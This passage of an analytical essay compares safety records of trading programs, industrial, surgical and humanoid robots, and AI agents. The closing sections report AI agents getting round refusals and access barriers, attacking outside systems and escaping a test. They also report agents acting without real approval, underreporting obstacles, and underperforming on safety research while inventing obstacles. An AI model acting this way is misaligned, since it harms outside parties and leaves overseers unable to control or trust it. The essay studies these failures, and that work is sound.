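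European Union rules that took effect in January 2018, and that Britain kept after leaving, regulate firms' own procedures in more detail. A firm must test a trading program away from the live market, and a designated manager must approve its release. Systems must be able to handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must have a kill switch. These requirements are close to a list of what Knight lacked. A kill switch can limit a failure that lasts for minutes, as Knight's did, but it can't stop a price fall that is over in half a second.

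*Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), an Oxford thesis, argues that the European regime wrongly assumes that simple execution programs, which carry out trades that someone has already decided on, are less risky than other trading programs. The flash crash supports this criticism, because a program that sells 9 percent of recent volume is about as simple as an execution program can be.

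### Halts that spread the trouble

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened to heavy selling after steep falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts under the price bands that day, in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had not opened or had stopped trading, so these traders could not tell what a basket was worth, and many stayed away. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down about 26 percent at one point, while the index was never down much more than 5 percent.

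The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $95 opens at $75 because of a few panicky orders, and its band allows a rise of 10 percent, as was usual just after the opening. The price can climb to $82.50 before a five-minute pause. If trading reopens there, the price can climb to $90.75 before a second pause, and only after that can it return to $95. Until then, the rule meant to protect sellers from bad prices keeps them from getting what the fund is worth.

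Here the repair for one breakdown helped to cause another, as the structural view predicts. The exchanges then changed how stocks reopen after a halt, with longer pauses and wider limits when buyers and sellers are badly out of balance. The same disorder in share funds does not seem to have returned in March 2020, when selling was far heavier, so these changes may have worked.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator then suspended the rule. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it happens and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. Setting the limits only two percentage points apart made this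 especially likely. The US circuit breaker, whose limits are further apart, halted trading on four days in March 2020. An industry group that studied those days found no clear sign of a magnet effect and judged that the halts had worked as intended.

On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading, then regained most of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements found no single cause, but thought an automatic pause in CME's sterling futures had probably made matters worse, because dealers elsewhere relied on the futures price and withdrew when it disappeared. A similar pause on the same exchange had helped in 2010. Pausing a market seems to help when buyers need time to return, but to do harm when traders in other markets need its prices.

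### Citigroup's basket of shares

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell briefly across Europe, and Sweden's main index dropped about 8 percent at its lowest point.

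Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the trader could override a pop-up containing 711 warnings after seeing only the first 18 lines, without scrolling down to read the rest. No control rejected the basket as a whole. British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

The automatic limits stopped 57 percent of the basket. A person stopped almost all the rest, after the program had sold less than 1 percent of what it received. The program worked slowly enough for someone to notice the mistake, whereas Knight's router did most of its damage before anyone understood the problem. The case supports human control as a backup when there is time to intervene, but it gives little support to the idea that a warning is a safeguard. Knight's staff ignored 97 messages and Citigroup's trader dismissed 711, and in both cases a limit that nobody could overlook would have prevented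 most of the harm.

A person made the initial error, so improving the selling program would not have prevented it. Better software around the trader would have, as would a simple cap on basket size. European rules on pre-trade limits had been in force for more than four years by then.

### More recent failures

Several later failures involved the market's own systems. On 24 January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange left a backup system running by mistake. The exchange's computers started the day as if trading were already under way and skipped the opening auctions for many stocks. Exchanges cancelled trades in more than 250 of them. Price bands are meant to stop shares from trading far from their recent price. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the service that distributes the bands allowed Berkshire Hathaway shares, worth more than $600,000 each, to trade at about $185.

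In April 2025, when new US tariffs alarmed investors, the S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent one day and 6 percent the next without triggering the first circuit breaker. On the following trading day, the index rose several percent within minutes on a false report that the tariffs would be paused, then fell again after the White House denied it. Despite these swings, trading remained orderly, and the exchanges did not have to cancel large numbers of trades at absurd prices.

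Cryptocurrency exchanges, which have no common circuit breaker, did worse on 10 October 2025. Over about a day, they automatically closed some $19 billion of positions that investors held with borrowed money. The forced sales pushed prices down, which triggered further forced sales. Stock markets might behave roughly like this without their safeguards, but the comparison is loose because crypto investors borrow far more heavily. CME had the opposite problem on 28 November 2025, when a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped its trading for more than ten hours.

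Official bodies in this period worried less about a repeat of the 2010 flash crash than about what more capable programs might do. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and all sell at once under stress, and that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI. None of these warnings was based on a crash that AI had already caused.

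The Bank's first worry predates the current models. Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011), in *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, a review for the British government, suggested that the apparent variety of traders may be an illusion that disappears under stress. Two programs that behave differently on ordinary days can both have a rule to sell when prices swing too much.

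### Contained or only moved

In 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden spikes and drops in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. Most were small and ended without intervention. But the researchers noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in danger. Nobody can approve or interrupt a trade during such a brief event, so the only possible safeguards are limits set in advance.

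On the containment reading, such limits are enough. In 2010, automatic limits acted where people were too slow, and regulators then extended similar limits to single stocks and to brokers. Trades at one cent have become very rare in US shares. Since Knight's loss, no US broker is known to have lost as much through runaway orders, although trading has become faster and its volume has grown. Defenders of this reading claim only that sudden breaks stay small and brief, which is the kind of stability Chin and colleagues recommend.

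The structural reading starts from how disruption spreads between markets. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the flash crash had "no one culprit", and described how traders working across several markets carried the disruption from one to the next within minutes. A price band covers one stock, a pre-trade limit covers one firm and an exchange's pause covers one exchange, but disruption passes between stocks, firms and exchanges. The disorder in funds in 2015 and the fall of the pound in 2016 both grew through such connections. Kirilenko and colleagues also mention the violent swing in US government bonds on 15 October 2014, in one of the world's largest and most actively traded markets, and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

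The containment view seems right about the size of the damage in US share trading, where the safeguards are strongest, but the structural view seems right that breakdowns keep happening. Sudden ones have continued in bonds, currencies and crypto, and some of the newer failures began in the safeguards or the systems around them. Breakdowns have certainly changed in kind, and they have probably become smaller where regulators added limits, but there is no good evidence that they have become rarer overall.

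A handful of cases can't show how often these breakdowns happen. If crashes on the scale of 2010 happened once every ten years on average, there would still be about a 20 percent chance of seeing none in the 16 years after 2010, so the absence of an exact repeat is only modest evidence that the safeguards work. Like the investigations of self-driving cars, the reconstructions are better evidence of how a failure happened than of how often to expect one.

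The regulators' 2010 report on the flash crash did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with placing huge E-Mini orders that he never intended to fill, in order to move prices. They said he had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to faking orders. Economists still disagree about how much he mattered and about the large sale itself. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data firm Nanex, which argued that the seller never placed orders that needed an immediate buyer, and a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half the seller's orders did. Regulators designed most of the new safeguards before they knew about Sarao, but a price band works the same way whoever started the fall.

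## Injury records of industrial, surgical and humanoid robots

Industrial robots have worked in American car plants since 1961, so engineers have had more time to fix their faults than those of driverless cars or trading programs. It is still hard to tell whether accidents have become rarer, because the agencies that record workplace injuries rarely know how many robots are in use or how many hours people spend near them. Most of the evidence therefore consists of injury counts rather than injury rates.

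### Deaths and injuries at work

The first known American robot death came in 1979. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. In 1984 another worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the robot pinned the worker against a fixed pole. The US public health agency CDC (1985) believed this was the country's first robot death, which suggests that records were incomplete. The agency noted that the barrier had probably been less effective at stopping people who entered on purpose than those who wandered in.

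Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match. The search found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, and where the type of maintenance was recorded, the worker had usually been freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

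Clearing a jam or wiping a sensor is dangerous because a robot that is standing still may only be waiting for a signal. The work can supply that signal and restart the robot with the worker in the way. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them. A machine that restarts in this way can kill someone even if it is reliable in Leveson's sense.

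The number of deaths hardly changed over the 26 years. Layne counted seven in the first six years and between seven and nine in each five-year period after that. Meanwhile, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If the number of robots working in American factories only tripled, deaths per robot fell by two-thirds, which is the kind of progress the teething view predicts.

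The count is uncertain. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Robots have no agreed definition, and Layne thinks the keyword search probably missed some cases. The census also allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so a keyword search would find a larger share of the later deaths, which could hide a decline.

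*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,076 claims. The yearly number fell by 51 percent overall and by 66 percent in manufacturing, from 68 claims to 23. Suresh and colleagues tentatively credit new safety standards. The manufacturing figure compares 2001 with 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks. But the downward trend across the whole period was also statistically significant, so the pandemic cannot explain all of the decline. Ohio's factories also employed far fewer people by 2020, and Suresh and colleagues could not calculate claim rates. Most very large employers insure themselves, so the data probably leave out many of the state's biggest robot users.

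Many of the Ohio claims did not involve a control failure. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and in at least 19 percent of claims the robot had no power. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents involving severe injuries in federal reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly fractured legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured robot operators from 2009 to 2019, or roughly 35 a year. None of these sources is enough to calculate the injury rate per hour worked beside a robot.

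### Fences, stops and force limits

Murashov, Hearl and Howard note in *Working safely with robot workers* (2016) that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. Engineers made them safer mainly by keeping people away, and later by limiting the robots' speed and force near people.

| Safeguard | How it protects people | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Opening the gate stops the robot | Someone climbs over, disables the switch or restarts the robot with a person inside |
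| Emergency stop | Pressing a button halts the robot | Nobody reaches the button in time |
| Lockout | A worker padlocks the power off and keeps the key | The worker skips it for a quick job |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Sensors slow or stop the robot as a person approaches | A sensor misses the person, or the robot takes too long to stop |
| Power and force limiting | The robot moves gently enough that a collision should not injure anyone | The robot is holding something sharp |

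Speed and separation monitoring adds up the distances a robot and a person will cover before the robot stops. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to a person and another 0.4 seconds to stop. It travels 0.1 metres before it starts braking and about 0.2 metres while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in the same half-second. The robot must therefore detect the person at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors.

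Force limits allow people to work in contact with robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets maximum forces for different parts of the body, based partly on experiments that measured when volunteers began to feel pain. A robot may squeeze a hand with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but may press on a face with only 65 newtons. The easiest way to comply is to slow the robot down, because halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. But a slower robot gets less done, so companies still put many fast or heavy robots behind fences.

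Most of these measures restrict the robot without making it more capable. A fence works equally well however intelligent the robot is, just as a price limit in a market works whatever strategy a trading program follows. If Suresh and colleagues are right about the standards, Ohio's injuries fell largely because engineers improved the safeguards around the robots. People who see control failures as passing defects can fairly call this a success for diagnosis and repair. But it is little evidence for the stronger hope that machines become safe to leave unrestricted as they become more capable.

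The structural view explains why so many of the remaining deaths happen during maintenance. Even a much better robot will sometimes jam, and then somebody has to go inside the fence. Layne recommends guarding the enclosure, shutting off all power and using lockout, and workers who did this every time would avoid most of the accidents the study describes. But even with better robot software, workers will still be tempted to skip these steps to save a few minutes.

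### Robots in the operating theatre

Surgeons cannot put a fence between the robot and the patient. With the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console throughout the operation. The record of surgical robots therefore shows what can go wrong even when a trained person is in control.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer, Leveson and colleagues (2015) examined 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. They used software to extract details from the written accounts and checked the results by hand. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,078 cases, including 52 injuries and two deaths, an instrument did something unintended, such as moving without the surgeon's command or switching itself on. More often, a burnt or broken piece of an instrument fell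 into the patient.

A report does not mean that the robot caused the harm, because surgery is dangerous anyway and most reports of deaths contained little or no information about the cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and found that about 62 percent of injuries involved a malfunction. They attributed about a third of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7 percent to operator mistakes.

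Because the manufacturer publishes the number of operations, Alemzadeh and colleagues could calculate rates. From 2007 on, the combined rate of injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations. The rate of malfunctions fell after 2006, although broken and sparking instruments remained about as common. So the machines may have become more reliable without patients becoming safer, perhaps because surgeons took on harder operations. Deaths were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Surgeons in the latter group had more experience with the robot, and their operations were often simpler.

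Total reports, by contrast, roughly doubled, from an average of 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. The increase probably reflects changes in reporting more than changes in the robots, because the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012 and bad publicity followed in 2013.

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations from January 2015 to June 2025, about 30 percent below the earlier combined rate. But Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated the earlier rate from American operations, while Hsieh and Huang's total of 15.9 million appears to be worldwide, since Intuitive, the manufacturer, counts just over 20 million patients in all countries since the robot's introduction (*20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally*, 2026). If about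 70 percent of the operations took place in the United States and nearly all the reports came from there, the American rate has not improved.

Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, a newer model that works through a single incision, had about 30 times the rate of reported injuries of the established X and Xi models and about six times the rate of deaths. The design is not necessarily to blame, because surgeons may use the SP for different patients and hospitals may report more about an unfamiliar machine. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a new model is as safe as an older one.

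Hospital studies suggest that harm from the robot itself is rare. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled such studies and found malfunction-related injuries in about 0.01 percent of operations, or 10 per 100,000. This is lower than Hsieh and Huang's figure partly because it excludes injuries with other causes. As long as a hospital has staff who can operate without the robot, they can often finish by hand when it fails, as happened in 780 of the cases that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected.

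Even basic rates are missing for other surgical robots. Australia received 48 reports about robots used in joint replacement in 2025, up from 16 the year before, according to *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*. The number of operations is available for only two financial years, neither covering 2025, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from wider use.

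### Robots that can fall over

Companies are now building humanoid robots to work in places designed for people, including factories and eventually homes. This weakens two of the oldest safeguards, fences and emergency stops. Fencing off a robot meant to work beside people defeats its purpose, and an emergency stop can create a new danger. Brakes hold a factory arm in place when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay balanced, so without power it falls, possibly onto someone nearby.

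Engineers can program a humanoid robot to crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this takes time and requires working motors, sensors and software. If faulty software caused the emergency, it can't be trusted to lower the robot safely. A dependable stop therefore needs a separate control system that still works when the main one fails, and even that cannot help if a leg breaks or the battery suddenly dies.

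In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that large walking robots are not yet safe to be near. When they start to tip, their motors put a lot of energy into the legs to restore balance, and the legs push the surplus into the ground within a fraction of a second if the correction works. If it fails, the legs swing freely with all that energy and can badly injure anyone they hit. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size robot while it walks, and recalls being too close to one when it fell.

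He adds that the apparent safety of small humanoids is misleading. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight (2 × 2 × 2), along with the energy its motors must supply. The energy of a fall rises even more, to 16 times as much, because the larger robot's centre of gravity also drops twice as far.

The real increase may be smaller, because engineers do not have to scale every part equally and can use lighter materials, padding or springier legs. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the basic physics holds regardless. Better balancing software should make falls rarer, as the teething view predicts, while larger robots make each fall more harmful. The structural view predicts this combination.

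A reader who identified as one of the makers of Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, commented on the essay that companies can keep humanoids in separate work areas for now. The reader expected a version that could safely leave those areas within about 24 months and called that estimate conservative, but Brooks was unconvinced. Separation would probably protect workers as well as it does with other industrial robots, but it offers little to someone who needs a robot's help getting out of bed.

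Safety standards are also incomplete. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 for the first time in 14 years. The new edition incorporates the guidance on force limits and treats safe collaboration as a property of the whole application rather than of the robot, since a force-limited arm holding a knife is still dangerous. It does not solve the problem of machines that fall when they stop. In 2025 a working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. That standard would cover only industrial robots, so it would not settle what a humanoid must do to be safe in a home.

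The best-known legal case about humanoid safety so far concerns a warning rather than an injury. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the US company Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California. His complaint alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. A complaint gives only one side's account, and measurements of how hard the robots strike would be better evidence. Injury records do not yet cover humanoids adequately, because Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio data in 2020, before companies had put many humanoids to work.

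## Tests of whether more capable AI stays within its limits

Researchers can also test machines that are too new to have an accident record. They set up a risky situation, put an older system and a more capable one through it, and count how often each exceeds its limits. If control failures are passing defects, the more capable system should exceed its limits less often.

Whether greater capability fixes a failure depends on its cause. If a delivery robot misjudges its grip and drops a parcel on someone's foot, the cause is incompetence, and a better robot will drop fewer parcels. If the owner tells the robot to be quick and it cuts through a crowded playground, the cause is misdirected competence. The robot is succeeding at the wrong task, and a faster one would make the problem worse. Greater capability fixes incompetence almost by definition, but it fixes misdirected competence only if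 the system also gets better at working out what people want and acts on it.

### Pricing programs that learn not to undercut each other

The best-studied example of misdirected competence comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave simulated firms pricing programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program was designed only to maximise its own firm's profit over time. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

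A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. Here the situation was the set of prices that the firms had charged in the previous round. After every round, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program often tries prices at random at first, then gradually does so less, and ends up charging whichever price has the highest score.

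In the main experiment, with two identical firms, profits settled about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. With four firms, they settled 56 percent of the way.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. To see why this keeps prices high, suppose each firm earns $150 a round at the high price, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns $190 for one round. If it then earns $105, $120 and $135 while prices recover, it gains $40 in the first round and loses $90 over the next three. After enough repetitions, the program gives undercutting a low score.

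Better learning does not remove the problem, because the high price is more profitable against a rival that retaliates. A program that learned faster would reach that price sooner. To make the programs compete, someone would have to change their goal, restrict how they respond to rivals or redesign the market.

*Artificial Collusion*, an article in the journal Management Science, objects that Q-learning reaches such results too slowly to matter to a firm, and only if competitors commit to the same program. In the main experiment, the programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. This would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. But a program that acted once a second would need about ten days, and a firm could also train its program in a simulation beforehand.

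Newer methods also learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reviews experiments with deep learning, which replaces the table of scores with a neural network. Several also ended in high prices, and in a 2026 study by Frick the programs reached them after much less training than Q-learning usually needs. The objection that programs learn too slowly to collude therefore applies to older programs and does not rule out collusion by better ones.

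### Traders that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) looked for the same behaviour in a simulated financial market. Their learning programs acted as speculators who had some information about an asset's true value. Such speculators profit by buying when the price is too low, but heavy buying pushes the price up and reduces the profit on each further share. If they all buy a little less, the price stays wrong for longer and they all earn more. However, each could earn even more by buying more while the others hold back.

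The programs learned to hold back without any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms, which arise under different conditions.

One is a price-trigger strategy, which resembles the retaliation between Calvano's firms. If the price moves more than cautious trading would explain, the programs all trade aggressively for a while, and the extra profit disappears. This works only if other people's trades rarely move the price at random, because otherwise a program cannot distinguish a rival's aggressive trading from random price moves. It also requires many investors who pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

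The other mechanism is a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose cautious trading always earns $10, while aggressive trading earns $42 half the time and loses $18 the other half, for an average of $12. A program starts with the correct score of 12 for aggressive trading and moves the score halfway to each new result. After one loss, the score falls to −3. The program then switches to cautious trading, and once it stops experimenting, it never tries aggressive trading again, so the score stays too low. A program whose first aggressive trades make money takes longer to reach the same point. If all the traders learn this way, they all become cautious, and their joint profits rise because none of them competes hard.

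A trading program can therefore do the same harm whether it learns well or badly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, describes over-pruning as "artificial stupidity" and says it persists even in efficient markets. A program that explored more patiently might avoid it. But in a market with little random trading, the same program could be better at price-trigger strategies, so improving the learning could replace accidental collusion with a form that looks more deliberate. In either case, prices carry less information and other investors find it harder to trade.

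In a Bloomberg piece, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) dismissed the study, pointing out that collusion requires a secret agreement and that the researchers themselves say there was none. His complaint about the word is fair, though the harm to other investors is the same whatever the behaviour is called. The distinction matters in practice because competition law in most countries prohibits agreements, not high profits, and a trading firm is unlikely to object to a program that makes more money. Whether the result counts as a control failure therefore depends on whether it is judged by what the law prohibits or by the law's purpose.

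### Robots that take instructions in words

Older factory robots repeat programmed movements. Some newer robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to turn a spoken or written request into a series of actions. Many use a vision-language model, which also interprets images. These robots can attempt tasks that nobody programmed, including dangerous ones.

Yin and colleagues tested simulated household robots on 750 tasks in *SafeAgentBench*, first released in December 2024. A careful robot should have refused the 450 tasks that were hazardous. The most cautious system refused only about 10 percent of those when the instructions were detailed. At least among the models tested, skill and caution did not improve together. The systems differed widely in how well they carried out tasks, but replacing one language model with another made little difference to how well they recognised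 danger.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge instructions that a robot might receive. Every model accepted at least one instruction that could cause serious harm, and several approved of taking away a person's wheelchair, crutches or cane. A robot would need good vision and a steady grip to do this, so better hardware would make such an instruction easier to carry out.

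Other failures happen simply because the model lacks the skill to do the task. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran *Butter-Bench*, a test in which language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and had to help deliver butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 95 percent for people controlling the same robot. Newer models will presumably do better.

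Many household dangers also depend on timing, because a robot may have to turn off a stove before it does something else. *IS-Bench* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models handle such dangers in 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 risks. Prompting the models to reason about safety made them handle more of the risks correctly, but they often completed fewer tasks. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, had more success with written rules. With rules generated partly from images of real situations, their models' judgements about what a robot should do matched people's about 84 percent of the time, more often than without rules. This result supports the view that control failures are passing defects, although answering questions about a scene is easier than acting safely in it.

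Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the failure rates are out of date. The more durable finding is that a robot can become better at carrying out instructions without becoming better at recognising which ones to refuse.

### Fewer lapses, more completed attacks

The most detailed comparisons between generations involve AI agents, language models that operate software on a person's behalf. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often the two models overstepped their limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

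| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an automated reviewer has refused an action | Trying to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: a warning or access barrier at work | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: very hard security puzzles | Attacking a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: office tasks | An unintended result, such as an unapproved purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
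| OpenAI: 54,218 past coding tasks, simulated again | Serious overreach | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| AISI: simulated security exercises | Completing an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's results match what the teething view predicts. The company designed the security-puzzle test after a group of its agents broke out of an earlier security test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It wanted to find out whether a model would again attack systems outside its task. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training but did not train Astra on this test.

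AISI's result suggests the opposite. Its researchers gave each model a difficult security exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated everything the tested model saw, so no real system was at risk. The filters that normally block hacking were off. GPT-5.5, a still older model, completed no attacks.

Skill may be part of the explanation. A model has to both attempt an attack and succeed, so a more skilled model can complete more attacks even if it tries less often. For example, an older model that tries in 60 of 100 runs and succeeds in a tenth of those completes 6 attacks, while a newer one that tries in only 35 but succeeds in four-fifths completes 28. Astra is more skilled than Sol. In a later AISI test, reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took control of a well-defended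 simulated company network in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. But skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than its predecessors, whether or not it completed an attack.

Astra went out of bounds far less often when its instructions were clearer. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's work, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 percent figure is well below the 29.2 percent that AISI later published, presumably because the tests or the way of counting differed. The drop suggests that much of the problem was a badly specified task, which engineers can correct. But people can write down only the limits they think of, and Astra still broke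 the explicit limit in two runs.

Astra also often asked for permission before it acted, which neither older model did, so in this respect it was better at seeking human control. The test had no person to answer these requests. Instead, an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes proceeded as if a person had approved, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor answering "no" might have prevented some of these attacks.

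None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. OpenAI changed Astra's training specifically to make it respect limits, so the improvement in OpenAI's own tests may owe little to greater intelligence. This counts against the hope that a smarter system will stay within its limits merely because it is smarter. It matters less for the teething view, because on that view improvement comes from diagnosis and repair.

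### The next two versions

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model had exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and it reported what it had done less accurately than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

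Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Giving up is a form of incompetence that persistence cures, but a persistent agent that meets a restriction is also more likely to look for a way around it. Reducing incompetence in this case seems to have made misdirected competence worse. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because GPT-6 Astra had been both more capable than Sol and more restrained in OpenAI's tests. Still, the gains in restraint did not carry over automatically to the next version, which suggests that companies have to secure them again each time.

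Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The company's safety document, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also more skilled. In AISI's test on the simulated company network, GPT-6.2 needed a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6. If lapses stay equally common while skill rises, each lapse can do more damage, which is a milder form of the "rarer but larger" pattern.

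OpenAI then found a new kind of failure in GPT-6 Astra. When the model worked on AI safety research, it added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's researchers gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 percent on the others, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Sol had shown no such gap. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Before Astra's release, AISI had tested it for sabotage of safety research and found none.

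On the other side, Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported in August 2026 that AI systems working as automated researchers had mitigated all ten of their target failures. If that approach holds up, more capable AI would also speed up repairs, helping them keep pace with new faults and strengthening the teething view. However, those targets were all failures that someone had already identified. After its Astra tests, AISI said that finding failures which earlier models never showed remains an urgent and unsolved problem. Astra's poor work on safety research is an example of such a failure.

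### From the laboratory to streets, markets and factories

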